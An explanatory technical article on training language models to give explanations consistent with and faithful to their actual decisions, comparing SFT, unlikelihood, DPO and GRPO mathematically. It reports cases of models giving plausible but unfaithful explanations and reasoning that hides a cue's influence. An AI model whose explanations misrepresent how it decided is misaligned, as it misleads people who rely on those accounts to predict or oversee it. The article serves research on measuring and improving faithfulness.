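# Why contrastive and negative examples matter for training properties of reasoning rather than outputs

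## What is a property of reasoning, and why does one good example not show it?

Large language models produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers first train a model to predict a huge body of existing text, then adjust it in a second phase, called post-training, so that it answers questions instead of just continuing them. People often ask these models to justify their answers, and many recent models write out reasoning before they answer. This text is useful as an explanation only if it reflects how the model reached its answer. Often it does not, and several research groups have tried to train models to do better. Some report that training on pairs of better and worse explanations worked when training models to copy good explanations did not.

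That finding is slightly odd, because copying good examples works for many other things. Much of what developers want from a model's text is a property of the output, which a reader can check from one answer. The reader can tell whether the answer is short or polite and, with a reference book, whether it is correct. A property of reasoning is a relation between the model's stated reasoning and how the model decides, so one output is not enough to show it. The reader needs to compare the text with something else, such as the model's answer to a different question or a measurement of which words in the prompt influenced the model.

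Formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves things about programs, defines this split exactly. *Specifying and Testing k-Safety Properties for Machine-Learning Models* (Christakis, Eniser and colleagues, 2022) applies it to machine learning with the example of a bank's credit-screening model. It takes one run to check the rule that the model should refuse a loan to anyone with no income. The model also should not refuse an applicant and then accept the same applicant on a lower income, but checking this takes two runs, since each decision may look right by itself. When chance affects the results, even two runs are too few, so one of the paper's specifications, for a simulated moon lander, compares ten games with ten slightly easier ones. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a language model can also give different answers and different explanations for identical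 inputs, so a single run is poor evidence that the model has or lacks a property.

### The hotel review

*A Necessary Step toward Faithfulness* (Zhao and Daumé, 2025) gives an example in which the task is to decide whether a hotel review is truthful or deceptive. GPT-4 cites the reviewer's use of "a lot of positive language" to justify both the verdict "truthful" and the verdict "deceptive" on the same review.

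Either explanation seems plausible alone, since both happy guests and people paid to write fake reviews use positive language. The fault appears only when the two are compared, because if positive language is the reason for calling the review truthful, it cannot also be the reason for calling it deceptive. Zhao and Daumé build on a criterion from the literature on human explanation, that an explanation must count against the opposite answer as well as for the given one. An explanation that fits both verdicts fails this criterion, whatever its other merits.

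Suppose a developer is collecting good explanations for a model to copy and comes across the one for "truthful". It is fluent and relevant, and the verdict may well be right, so a careful annotator would keep it. But nothing in it shows that the phrase is useless for telling the two kinds of review apart. No single example contains that information. A large collection of explanations might, though it is unclear whether a model could extract it.

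Better selection would not fully solve this, because the property also depends on which model made the decision. Two models can give the same answer for different reasons, and then a single explanation cannot be faithful to both, however good it is. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) compared models' explanations of their own answers with explanations that other models wrote after giving the same answer. A model's own explanation better predicted what it would do on related inputs, even when the other model was stronger.

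Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that training a system on example explanations mainly makes its explanations more plausible, meaning more convincing to people, and does not guarantee that they match the system's reasoning. They also think annotators could not label whether an explanation matches the reasoning, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge this would not need the explanation. Their worst case is a judge who believes a plausible but unfaithful account of why a model expects a defendant to reoffend.

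### Reasoning before the answer, and after it

In a post-hoc explanation, the model answers first and then writes a justification for that answer. In a chain of thought, it writes the reasoning first, and that reasoning becomes part of the input for the answer. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) found that chain of thought did not substantially outperform post-hoc explanation as a guide to GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's other answers. They had expected it to, roughly because reasoning written first can influence the answer. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) describe one way a chain of thought can go wrong, in which the model uses evidence selectively to reach a conclusion that seems predetermined.

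### Three families of measure

Nobody can measure the whole relation between a model's reasoning and its decision. Researchers measure parts of it, in broadly three ways.

One test is whether the explanation supports the answer over its negation. Zhao and Daumé use the model's own probabilities to measure how strongly it favours its verdict over the opposite one, before and after adding the explanation to the prompt. A good explanation shifts the odds towards the verdict. One that fits both verdicts equally well should barely change them. They found that some explanations shift the odds towards the opposite verdict.

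Another is to check whether the answer and the explanation depend on the same input words. This relies on feature attribution, which scores how much each input word contributed to an output. One common method hides parts of the input hundreds of times and tracks how the probability of the output changes. Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, compute these scores once for the answer and once for the explanation, then compare the two rankings. In their example, the model picks the answer "windy" mostly because of the words "sails" and "windy". Its best explanation, about wind filling sails, relies on the same words, while its worst emphasizes calm seas. The rank correlations are 0.25 and 0.08, where 1 means identical rankings, so even the better explanation matches only loosely. Admoni and colleagues note that human annotators cannot assess this property directly,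 since it lies in the model's internal signals.

The measure also depends heavily on how one computes attribution. When Admoni and colleagues ranked the same explanations with two attribution methods, across 10,880 questions, the methods agreed on the best explanation only about a fifth of the time. With five explanations per question, that is the rate expected by chance.

The last family, counterfactual simulatability, measures whether someone who reads the reasoning can predict the model's answer to a changed input. Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a BLT in Casablanca. It said yes, explaining that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people do not commonly eat pork. A reader would expect the same answer about pork belly, but GPT-4 said no. The explanation was neither false nor illogical, yet it misled anyone who used it to predict the model's answers. Across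 their tests, an explanation's plausibility did not correlate with how well it predicted the model's other answers. The measure does seem to capture something real, though. When Chen and colleagues forced a model to argue for the answer it had not chosen, the share of correct predictions fell from 83.4% to 38.2%.

Newer models still make this kind of error. Mayne and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 a dilemma in which driving straight on kills four men and swerving kills four women. It chose to drive on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the sexes were swapped, it chose to swerve. Explanations still helped overall, removing 11% to 37% of the prediction errors that observers made without them across 18 models. But 5% to 15% of explanations led all five observer models to the wrong prediction. Confidence doesn't help identify the misleading explanations. In *Would this change your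 answer?* (2026), models trained to explain themselves made specific, confident claims about changed inputs that were often wrong, and these misled the stronger observers.

Many studies use a narrower form of the same test, built on a cue, which is a hint in the prompt that can sway the answer, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is X". Researchers remove the cue and check whether the answer changes. If it does, faithful reasoning should have mentioned the cue. If it doesn't, faithful reasoning should not have attributed the answer to the cue. Hase and Potts stress that this does not measure whether following the professor is a good idea, so even a very deferential model can pass if its reasoning mentions the deference.

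A good score in one family of measures does not imply a good score in another. As Admoni and colleagues observe, an explanation may make the verdict more likely while relying on quite different words from those that led to the verdict. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, ran a range of existing tests on the same 11 models and five tasks and got widely differing results. So when a training method "improves explanations", it matters a good deal which measure improved.

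### Consistency and faithfulness

Parcalabescu and Frank also conclude that these tests measure the consistency of explanations, not their faithfulness. Consistency is agreement between an explanation and the model's decision, or among its explanations and answers on related inputs. Faithfulness is how accurately the stated reasoning reflects the process that produced the answer. Consistency is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. A model might compute its answer in one set of parameters and its explanation in another, and the two could agree even if the explanation didn't describe how the answer was computed. Jacovi and Goldberg add that one counterexample can show that a way of explaining is unfaithful, while proving it faithful would mean checking a very large number of inputs, perhaps all of them. They recommend treating faithfulness as a matter of degree.

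A model's reasoning can also be consistent but wrong. *Towards Consistent Natural-Language Explanations via Explanation-Consistency Finetuning* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that says sparrows can fly because all birds can fly, and then says that penguins cannot. The model could become consistent by no longer claiming that all birds can fly, or by claiming that penguins can fly even though they can't.

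### The training methods, and where the text comes from

Four training methods come up often. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the probability of example texts, token by token. It is the usual form of imitation for language models and was the first common way to post-train them. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on preference pairs, which are two responses to the same prompt, one chosen as better and the other rejected as worse. It widens the gap in log-probability between them, relative to a frozen reference model. Unlikelihood training lowers the probability of text marked as bad and doesn't need a good example to pair with it. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own samples, a reward scores them, and training makes each sample more or less likely according to its score. According to *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), DPO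 and an RL method called GRPO had become the gold standard for post-training.

*Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues, 2019) introduced unlikelihood training to reduce repetition in text written by language models. In one test, 43% of the short word sequences in a model's text were repeats, compared with 0.5% in human text. Repetition is a property of the output, so negative examples (texts a model is trained to make less likely) can be useful for more than reasoning. A success with them therefore does not by itself show that reasoning has a special need for them.

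The methods also differ in where their training text comes from. Training is off-policy when the text comes from a fixed collection or another model, and on-policy when the current model writes it during training. *When Teacher Guidance Misleads* (2026) gives the usual argument for on-policy training, which is that the model trains on the kind of text it will produce in use.

*On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (Han, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026) compares off-policy and on-policy training on the same task. One prompt is a multiple-choice question about inflation and savings, with the false line "THE ANSWER IS C" added. In the off-policy version, the model answers the clean question once, and SFT trains it to reproduce that saved response when the misleading line is present. In the on-policy version, the model generates a new response to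 the misleading prompt at every step, and a frozen copy of the model, given only the clean question, scores each token of that response.

DPO often falls in between. Zhao and Daumé, like Admoni and colleagues, sample explanations from the model itself, rank them, and then train on that fixed set. The explanations start as the model's own text but stay the same as training changes the model. Admoni and colleagues accept this as a limitation, since the trained model is no longer quite the one whose answers the explanations matched.

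### Three things that go by the name of contrast

The word "contrast" does a lot of work in this literature, and it covers three different things.

Training on negative examples can mean just making a bad output less likely, as unlikelihood training does. It can also mean training on preference pairs, where the rejected explanation matters because of how it differs from the chosen one. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) reserves "contrastive" for cases like the second, where the loss (the quantity that training tries to reduce) comes from comparing examples rather than from each one separately.

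Contrast can also mean a pair of inputs, which doesn't require any negative examples. Han and colleagues' "contrastive prompts" are the inflation question with and without the misleading line, and the off-policy version of their training contains no bad outputs, only good responses to copy. Their method is a form of consistency training, which *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) defines as any training that encourages similar outputs across related inputs or sampling procedures without labelled target outputs.

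Some methods combine these. Hase and Potts run a model on a question with and without a cue, and compare the two answers to find reasoning that omits the cue's influence. The model then rewrites that reasoning to mention the cue. Training raises the probability of the rewritten version and applies an unlikelihood penalty to the original. Hase and Potts call their objective contrastive, but it doesn't quite meet Lambert's definition because it scores the good and bad text separately and adds the results. If such a method beats plain imitation, the improvement could come from the paired inputs, the rewriting or the penalty.

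Two questions therefore need evidence. The first is whether a model must train on text marked as worse to learn a relation between its reasoning and its decisions, or whether well-chosen good examples are enough. The second is whether, when training with worse examples works better, the improvement comes from those examples or from something used alongside them, such as paired inputs or the model's own samples.

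## What does each training objective do to the probabilities of good and bad text?

A language model with parameters $\theta$ assigns a probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ to every possible response $y$ to a prompt $x$. This is the product of the probabilities of the response's tokens $y_t$, each given the prompt and the earlier tokens $y_{<t}$. Training changes $\theta$ to make some responses more likely, and because the probabilities sum to one, others must become less likely. SFT, unlikelihood training, DPO and RL differ in which responses they directly make more or less likely, and in how the probabilities of the other responses change as a result.

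*DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced the RL method GRPO, writes the updates for SFT, DPO and several kinds of RL in one form, as an average over training tokens of

$$\text{weight} \times \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

The second factor, the gradient, is the direction of parameter change that raises the token's log-probability fastest. A positive weight makes the token more likely and a negative weight makes it less likely. In SFT the weight is always 1. The other methods also use negative weights, and they differ mainly in how large those weights are and when they shrink.

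### A model with three outputs

Suppose a model that has to explain a verdict writes a consistent explanation with probability 0.20, an inconsistent one with probability 0.10, and generic text with probability 0.70. Like a real language model, it computes a score $z_i$, called a logit, for each of these three outputs and converts the logits to probabilities with the softmax function, $p_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. We also assume that training can move each logit freely, which is not true of real models.

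SFT minimises the negative log-probability of an example text:

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

For a single output $c$, the gradient of $\log p_c$ with respect to logit $z_i$ is $1 - p_c$ if $i$ is $c$, and $-p_i$ otherwise. So SFT raises the target's logit and lowers the logit of every other output in proportion to that other output's probability. One step of size 1 on the consistent explanation changes the logits by +0.8, −0.1 and −0.7, which makes the new probabilities about 0.50, 0.10 and 0.39.

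The consistent explanation was twice as likely as the inconsistent one and is now about five times as likely. But the model is as likely as before to write the inconsistent one, because the consistent explanation gained probability almost entirely from generic text. A second step lowers the inconsistent explanation's probability to 0.08, and enough steps would nearly eliminate it. SFT can remove bad text in this example, but only as a side effect of making good text more likely. It may work less well on real models, because similar texts share parameters, so raising the probability of one can raise the probability of the other.

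### Penalising bad text

The most direct alternative is to run SFT in reverse and lower the log-probability of the inconsistent explanation. One unit step of this plain descent changes the logits by +0.2, −0.9 and +0.7, giving probabilities of about 0.14, 0.02 and 0.83. The inconsistent explanation almost disappears, but the consistent one also loses more than a quarter of its probability. The objective doesn't specify which of the remaining outputs is good. It also has no stopping point, because log-probability has no lower bound.

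Unlikelihood training uses a gentler penalty. At each token, Welleck and colleagues minimise

$$L_t = -\alpha \sum_{c \in C_t} \log\big(1 - \pi_\theta(c \mid x, y_{<t})\big) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

Here $C_t$ is a set of tokens to discourage, which in their work on repetition were words that had already appeared, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. The last term is ordinary SFT on the correct token. For a discouraged token with probability $p$, the gradient of the penalty is

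$$\nabla_\theta\big[-\log(1-p)\big] = \frac{p}{1-p}\,\nabla_\theta \log p.$$

This is plain descent multiplied by $p/(1-p)$. In the example that factor is 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11, so one step of the penalty alone barely changes the probabilities, giving 0.19, 0.09 and 0.72. Adding the SFT term with $\alpha = 1$ gives 0.50, 0.09 and 0.41, which is close to the result of SFT alone.

*Straight to the Gradient* (2021) argues that the combined loss can lower the correct token's probability when the discouraged token is very likely, because training drives the gradient towards zero and a lower probability for the correct token gives a smaller gradient in this case. This reasoning seems mistaken, since gradient descent follows the slope of the loss whether or not that makes the gradient smaller, and a higher logit for the correct token always lowers the combined loss. The objection is stronger against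 the penalty alone, which does take some probability from the consistent explanation in the example.

Because of the factor $p/(1-p)$, it matters whether the penalty applies to each token or to the whole text. Suppose an explanation has 100 tokens, each with probability 0.5. With a token-level penalty, the factor is 1 at every token. With a penalty on the whole explanation, $p$ is $0.5^{100}$, or about $8 \times 10^{-31}$, and the gradient effectively vanishes. Even if each token had probability 0.9, the factor for the whole explanation would be only about 0.00003. Hase and Potts's penalty on reasoning that omits a cue would do almost nothing if they computed it from the probability of the whole chain of thought.

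Despite its name, the "sequence-level" version from Welleck and colleagues penalises individual tokens. The model writes a continuation, and the loss penalises the tokens that belong to repeated phrases. *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason through Learning and Forgetting* (Ni, Nie and colleagues, 2025) defines the penalty in terms of the whole text. Its models were trained on two arithmetic puzzles, with SFT on correct solutions and an unlikelihood loss on failed ones. The paper describes the factor as an adaptive penalty that falls harder on likelier failures. This is true, but a long solution would receive almost no penalty. Puzzle solutions are short and follow a rigid format, so some may be likely enough for the penalty to matter. The penalty improved success rates by 1 to 3 percentage points on average. Better training solutions helped far more, raising one model's success rate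 from 32.5% to 56.1% without any penalty.

The problem with penalising tokens one at a time is that most of the tokens in a bad explanation are fine. If an explanation says that a hotel review "uses a lot of positive language" and is therefore deceptive, a penalty on every token also discourages words that good explanations need. Ni and colleagues analyse an opening that appears equally often in correct and failed solutions. Their loss gives SFT a weight of $1-\alpha$ and the penalty a weight of $\alpha$, and it is minimised when the opening has probability $1-\alpha$, so they keep $\alpha$ at 0.001 or less.

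### Training on the difference

DPO uses the bad text only in comparison with a good one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derive it from an existing form of RL, in which a model maximises a reward $r(x,y)$ while staying close to a frozen reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The penalty for drifting away is $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The best possible model for this problem is

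$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Computing $Z(x)$ would mean summing over every possible response, which is impractical. But one can rearrange the equation to express the reward through the model:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

Rafailov and colleagues then assume that the probability of a person preferring response $y^+$ to response $y^-$ is $\sigma(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-))$, where $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$ turns any number into a probability. Both responses answer the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels in the subtraction. The loss for one preference pair is then

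$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(\beta m), \qquad m = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}.$$

The margin $m$ measures how much further apart the two log-probabilities are than in the reference model. The gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)\big].$$

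In the three-output example, a unit step along the bracketed difference raises the consistent explanation's logit by 1, lowers the inconsistent one's by 1, and leaves generic text's unchanged. The probabilities become about 0.42 for the consistent explanation, 0.03 for the inconsistent one and 0.55 for generic text. The consistent explanation gains a little less than under SFT, while the inconsistent one loses most of its probability.

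A real DPO step is this one multiplied by $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)$. At the start $m$ is zero, so the multiplier is $\beta/2$, or 0.05 if $\beta$ is 0.1. It shrinks slowly as the model learns to separate the pair. At that $\beta$, it falls to a fifth of its starting value only when the ratio of the good response's probability to the bad one's has grown by a factor of about 3.5 billion. Two 100-token responses can reach that if the ratio grows by about 25% per token. But if the responses differ in a single word, DPO keeps pushing down the bad response's word long after its probability has become negligible. Still, Rafailov and colleagues found that a model could degenerate without the multiplier.

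The loss depends only on how probable the good response is relative to the bad one. It improves if the good response's probability rises, but also if both probabilities fall and the bad response's falls faster.

### Comparing a group of samples

GRPO, short for group relative policy optimisation, has the model write a group of $G$ responses $y_1, \dots, y_G$ to one prompt. A reward $r_i$ scores each response, and the method converts the scores to advantages:

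$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)},$$

where std is the standard deviation. Suppose six of eight samples earn a reward of 1 and two earn 0. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each rewarded sample gets an advantage of about +0.58 and each failure about −1.73. The failures have three times the weight because there are a third as many of them. If only one sample in eight had earned the reward, its advantage would be +2.65 and each failure's would be −0.38.

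Training then maximises

$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t}\Big(\min\big[\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big] - \beta D_{\text{KL}}\Big)\right].$$

$\mathbb{E}$ is the average over prompts and samples, and $|y_i|$ is the number of tokens in a response. The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ is a token's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the model that wrote the sample. The clip function limits this ratio to within $\varepsilon$ of 1, so that no token benefits from a very large change. $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the KL divergence from the reference model. If the model updates only once per batch of samples, $\rho_{i,t}$ is 1 and, apart from the KL term, the gradient is simple:

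$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_t A_i\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})\right].$$

GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. As Lambert notes, this gives larger advantages on questions where the samples' rewards barely differ, such as those a model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. If every sample succeeds or every sample fails, every advantage is zero, and *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) points out that the only gradient then comes from the KL term. A model that never writes a consistent explanation would therefore learn nothing about consistency from GRPO, whereas SFT and DPO could use examples from other sources.

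Suppose that in the three-output model the consistent explanation earns a reward of 1 and the other two outputs earn 0. With enough samples to match the true probabilities, a step of size 1 changes the probabilities to 0.34 for the consistent explanation, 0.11 for the inconsistent one and 0.56 for generic text. The inconsistent explanation becomes slightly more likely despite its negative advantage, because generic text has the same advantage but is far more common, so the step lowers its probability much more.

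This step is exactly half the SFT step. In general, when rewards are 0 or 1, GRPO's average update on a prompt points the same way as SFT on the model's own successful samples, because subtracting the mean reward reduces noise in the update without changing its average. This leaves aside clipping, the KL term and the adjustment for length. Negative advantages therefore don't guarantee that training targets the particular failure a developer cares about, and the reward has to penalize that failure specifically. If the inconsistent explanation earns −1 while generic text still earns 0, the step gives probabilities of 0.29, 0.08 and 0.63.

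| One unit step | Consistent | Inconsistent | Generic |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Starting point | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| SFT on the consistent explanation | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.39 |
| Plain descent on the inconsistent one | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.83 |
| Unlikelihood penalty alone | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.72 |
| SFT plus unlikelihood | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.41 |
| Difference of log-probabilities (DPO's direction) | 0.42 | 0.03 | 0.55 |
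| GRPO, reward only for consistent | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.56 |
| GRPO, inconsistent scored below generic | 0.29 | 0.08 | 0.63 |

The rows show directions rather than speeds, since in practice each method has its own learning rate.

### Where the lost probability goes

Plain descent gave most of the probability it freed to generic text. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, call this the squeezing effect and show that it occurs even in simple logistic regression. When training lowers one output's probability, the most likely of the other outputs always gains probability, while unlikely ones tend to lose it. *Anchored Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that this update raises each other output's logit in proportion to that output's current probability. In the example, the logit for generic text rises by 0.7 and the logit for the consistent explanation by only 0.2.

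Squeezing gets worse when the bad text is already unlikely. Suppose the inconsistent explanation starts at 0.001 and generic text at 0.799. One step of plain descent lowers the consistent explanation from 0.20 to 0.12, a bigger loss than before, to suppress something the model almost never wrote. The unlikelihood factor prevents this because at $p = 0.001$ it is also about 0.001, so the penalty barely changes any probabilities. This makes the penalty fairly safe on single tokens, though the same factor makes it useless on whole long texts.

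The DPO step in the example caused no squeezing, because the two explanations were alternatives at the same point and the pushes on generic text cancelled. In real responses, this holds only up to the first word where the two differ. After that, the two responses have different preceding text, so every later token of the rejected response undergoes plain descent, scaled by DPO's multiplier. If another model or a person wrote the rejected response, many of those tokens may be very unlikely under the model being trained, and squeezing is worst when descent is applied to unlikely tokens.

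Ren and Sutherland tested this by training small models (0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters) on 5,000 preference pairs and tracking the probabilities of many kinds of response. During DPO, the chosen responses, the rejected ones and rephrasings of both all became less likely. Probability shifted to the most likely token at each position. The total log-probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63 in eight epochs (passes through the data), faster than that of the chosen responses had risen during SFT. These tokens don't necessarily form a good answer, and Ren and Sutherland suggest that this shift could explain why some models repeat phrases after preference training. Welleck and colleagues had used negative examples to reduce repetition, so the form of the penalty seems to matter a great deal.

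The probabilities of the rejected responses fell faster than those of the chosen ones, so the DPO loss kept improving. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) observes that a method which better preserves the probabilities of good responses may even have a smaller margin. A developer who monitors only the margin could miss that the chosen responses are becoming less likely.

Work from 2025 and 2026 has found related effects in RL. Because the model writes its own samples, training rarely penalizes very unlikely text, but it sometimes does. *SPS* (2026) describes how, once a few tokens dominate, GRPO moves probability from failed samples to those tokens instead of spreading it over other possible answers. *ANCORA* (2026) identifies a further problem with small groups. If one of $N$ samples is correct, training penalizes only the $N-1$ failures the model sampled, not the many other wrong answers it could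 have written. Over many steps, the model learns to avoid those particular failures, and the correct answer can lose probability in the process.

This decline in the likelihood of correct answers under GRPO is called "lazy likelihood displacement". *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) reports that it destabilised models learning to use a search tool. After about 120 training steps, the likelihood of correct responses dropped sharply, the gradients exploded and the reward began to fall.

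### When the good response becomes less likely

If each token's logit could be adjusted independently, a DPO step on a choice between two single tokens would always make the chosen token more likely. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) found in *Unintentional Unalignment* that in real models it often makes the chosen token less likely. They trained three models with DPO on one prompt at a time, with responses of one token each. The chosen token's probability fell at some point in every run, by between 0.21 and 0.96. They call such a fall likelihood displacement. It can be harmless, as when "Yes" loses probability to "yes". But when they trained one model to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 and that of "Yes" rose sharply.

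This happens because of how the model computes its logits. It summarises the text so far as a list of numbers called the hidden embedding, and each token has its own list, called its unembedding. A token's logit is the inner product of the two, which is large when they point the same way. A DPO step moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the chosen token's unembedding minus the rejected token's, which raises the logit of every token whose unembedding points in that direction.

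A made-up example with one number per token shows how this can go wrong. "Never" is at −2, "No" at −1 and "Yes" at +1, and their probabilities are 0.05, 0.85 and 0.10. The difference between "No" and "Never" is +1, so a unit step changes the three logits by −2, −1 and +1. The probabilities become about 0.01, 0.53 and 0.46. "No" is now 46 times as likely as "Never", up from 17 times, as intended. But "No" has also fallen from 0.85 to 0.53, while "Yes" has risen from 0.10 to 0.46.

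For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a measure of how likely a pair is to cause this, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let $H^+$ be the sum of the model's hidden embeddings over the tokens of the chosen response, and $H^-$ the same for the rejected one. Then

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H^+, H^- \rangle - \lVert H^+ \rVert^2,$$

where the angle brackets denote an inner product and the last term is the squared length of $H^+$. A higher score means that the model represents the two responses more similarly. When they trained models on sets of 512 pairs with different scores, the chosen responses lost more probability the higher the score, and gained when the score was low. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict this.

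The effect can defeat the purpose of the training. Razin and colleagues used DPO to teach Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. The model already refused often, so for more than 70% of the prompts, both responses in the pair were refusals. Training it to prefer one refusal to another lowered the probability of both and shifted probability towards responses that complied.

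This may affect explanations especially. A developer who wants to teach only consistency would want the two explanations in a pair to be otherwise alike, for example in topic, length and style. But a model is likely to represent such explanations similarly. The pairs that Zhao and Daumé sampled from a single model may well include some of this kind, as may Admoni and colleagues' pairs. If so, a rise in the ratio of consistent to inconsistent explanations would not show that the model writes consistent ones more often.

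DPO can raise the probability of the chosen response, although some researchers have concluded that it must lower it. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) summarises one argument for that conclusion. Averaged over text from the reference model, the log-ratio between the trained model's probabilities and the reference model's is the negative of a KL divergence, so it can never be positive. But this average covers good and bad text together, so the probability of good text can rise if that of bad text falls further, as it does in the three-output example and in Razin and colleagues' low-scoring pairs.

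### Remedies

The most common remedy adds SFT on the chosen response to the DPO loss. Pal and colleagues' *Smaug* (2024) proposed an early version, DPO-Positive, to stop preference training from lowering the chosen response. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, use

$$L = L_{\text{DPO}} - \alpha\,\frac{\log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{|y^+|},$$

where $y^+$ includes both the reasoning and the answer, $|y^+|$ is its length in tokens, and $\alpha$ balances the two terms. The added term works as a brake. SFT pulls weakly on text that is already likely and harder as that text becomes less likely. In the "No" and "Never" case, its pull on the hidden embedding, back towards "No", is 0.15 before the DPO step and 0.91 after it.

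Pang and colleagues tested this on grade-school maths problems. They sampled 30 solutions per problem from the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 chat model and paired solutions that reached the right answer with ones that did not. SFT on the chosen solutions gave 65.2% accuracy, DPO alone gave 61.8%, and one round with the combined loss gave 73.1%. Running SFT before DPO gave only 60.3%, so the positive term had to stay in place throughout training. The chosen solutions lost probability under plain DPO and gained it under the combined loss. Accuracy is a property of the output, so these results are little evidence about consistency. But they do mean that a plain DPO run failing to beat SFT is weak evidence that negative examples are useless.

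A developer can also choose different pairs. Razin and colleagues repeated their refusal training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, and refusal rates rose instead of falling. Adding an SFT term also prevented the fall but raised refusals less than filtering did. Pairs that contrast a refusal with a compliant answer tended to have lower scores than pairs of two refusals. For explanations, the same filter might remove the closely matched pairs that best isolate consistency.

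Several newer methods push the rejected response's probability down less strongly. *Gradient-Gated DPO* does this once the response is already very unlikely, because lowering its probability further teaches the model little and can damage other responses. This gives DPO something like the protection that unlikelihood training gets from its $p/(1-p)$ factor. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), on models that handle images as well as text, traces squeezing to "easy negatives", rejected responses that the model already separates well from the chosen ones. DPO's own multiplier should shrink the gradient on such pairs, but often not by enough.

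Ren and Sutherland reduce squeezing by running SFT on both the chosen and the rejected responses before DPO. This deliberately makes the rejected responses more likely, so DPO then pushes down on text that doesn't already have very little probability. With ChatGPT as the judge, the resulting model won 47% of comparisons against the standard recipe before DPO and 69% after four epochs of DPO. With Claude as the judge, the win rate rose from 47% to 60%. After six epochs, the win rates fell to 67% with ChatGPT and 54% with Claude.

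## Do preference pairs beat imitation at making explanations consistent?

To test this fairly, a researcher could collect explanations from a model, score them for consistency, and train two copies of it. One copy would imitate the high-scoring explanations through SFT. The other would train with DPO on the same high-scoring explanations, each paired with a low-scoring one for the same question. If the DPO copy became more consistent than the SFT copy, the low-scoring explanations would be the obvious reason, though not the only possible one.

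Two research groups have run roughly this test, and DPO beat SFT both times. Admoni and colleagues found a large difference, and Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a small one in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*. Zhao and Daumé also report that DPO beat SFT, but they trained their SFT models only on verdicts, without explanations, so their result doesn't show whether preference pairs work better than imitating explanations.

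### Copying the best explanations

Admoni and colleagues ran their comparison on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and ECQA, a set of about 10,900 multiple-choice questions that call for common sense. The model answers each question and then writes five explanations of its answer. An explanation's consistency is the Spearman rank correlation between its attribution scores and the answer's, which come from LIME, a method that hides parts of the prompt:

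$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_{i=1}^{m} d_i^2}{m(m^2-1)}.$$

Here $m$ is the number of words (strictly, tokens) and $d_i$ is the difference between word $i$'s rank for the answer and its rank for the explanation. If a prompt had four words and the top two swapped places between the two rankings, the squared differences would sum to 2 and the correlation would be 0.8. Unrelated rankings give a correlation near 0. Admoni and colleagues multiply their scores by 100.

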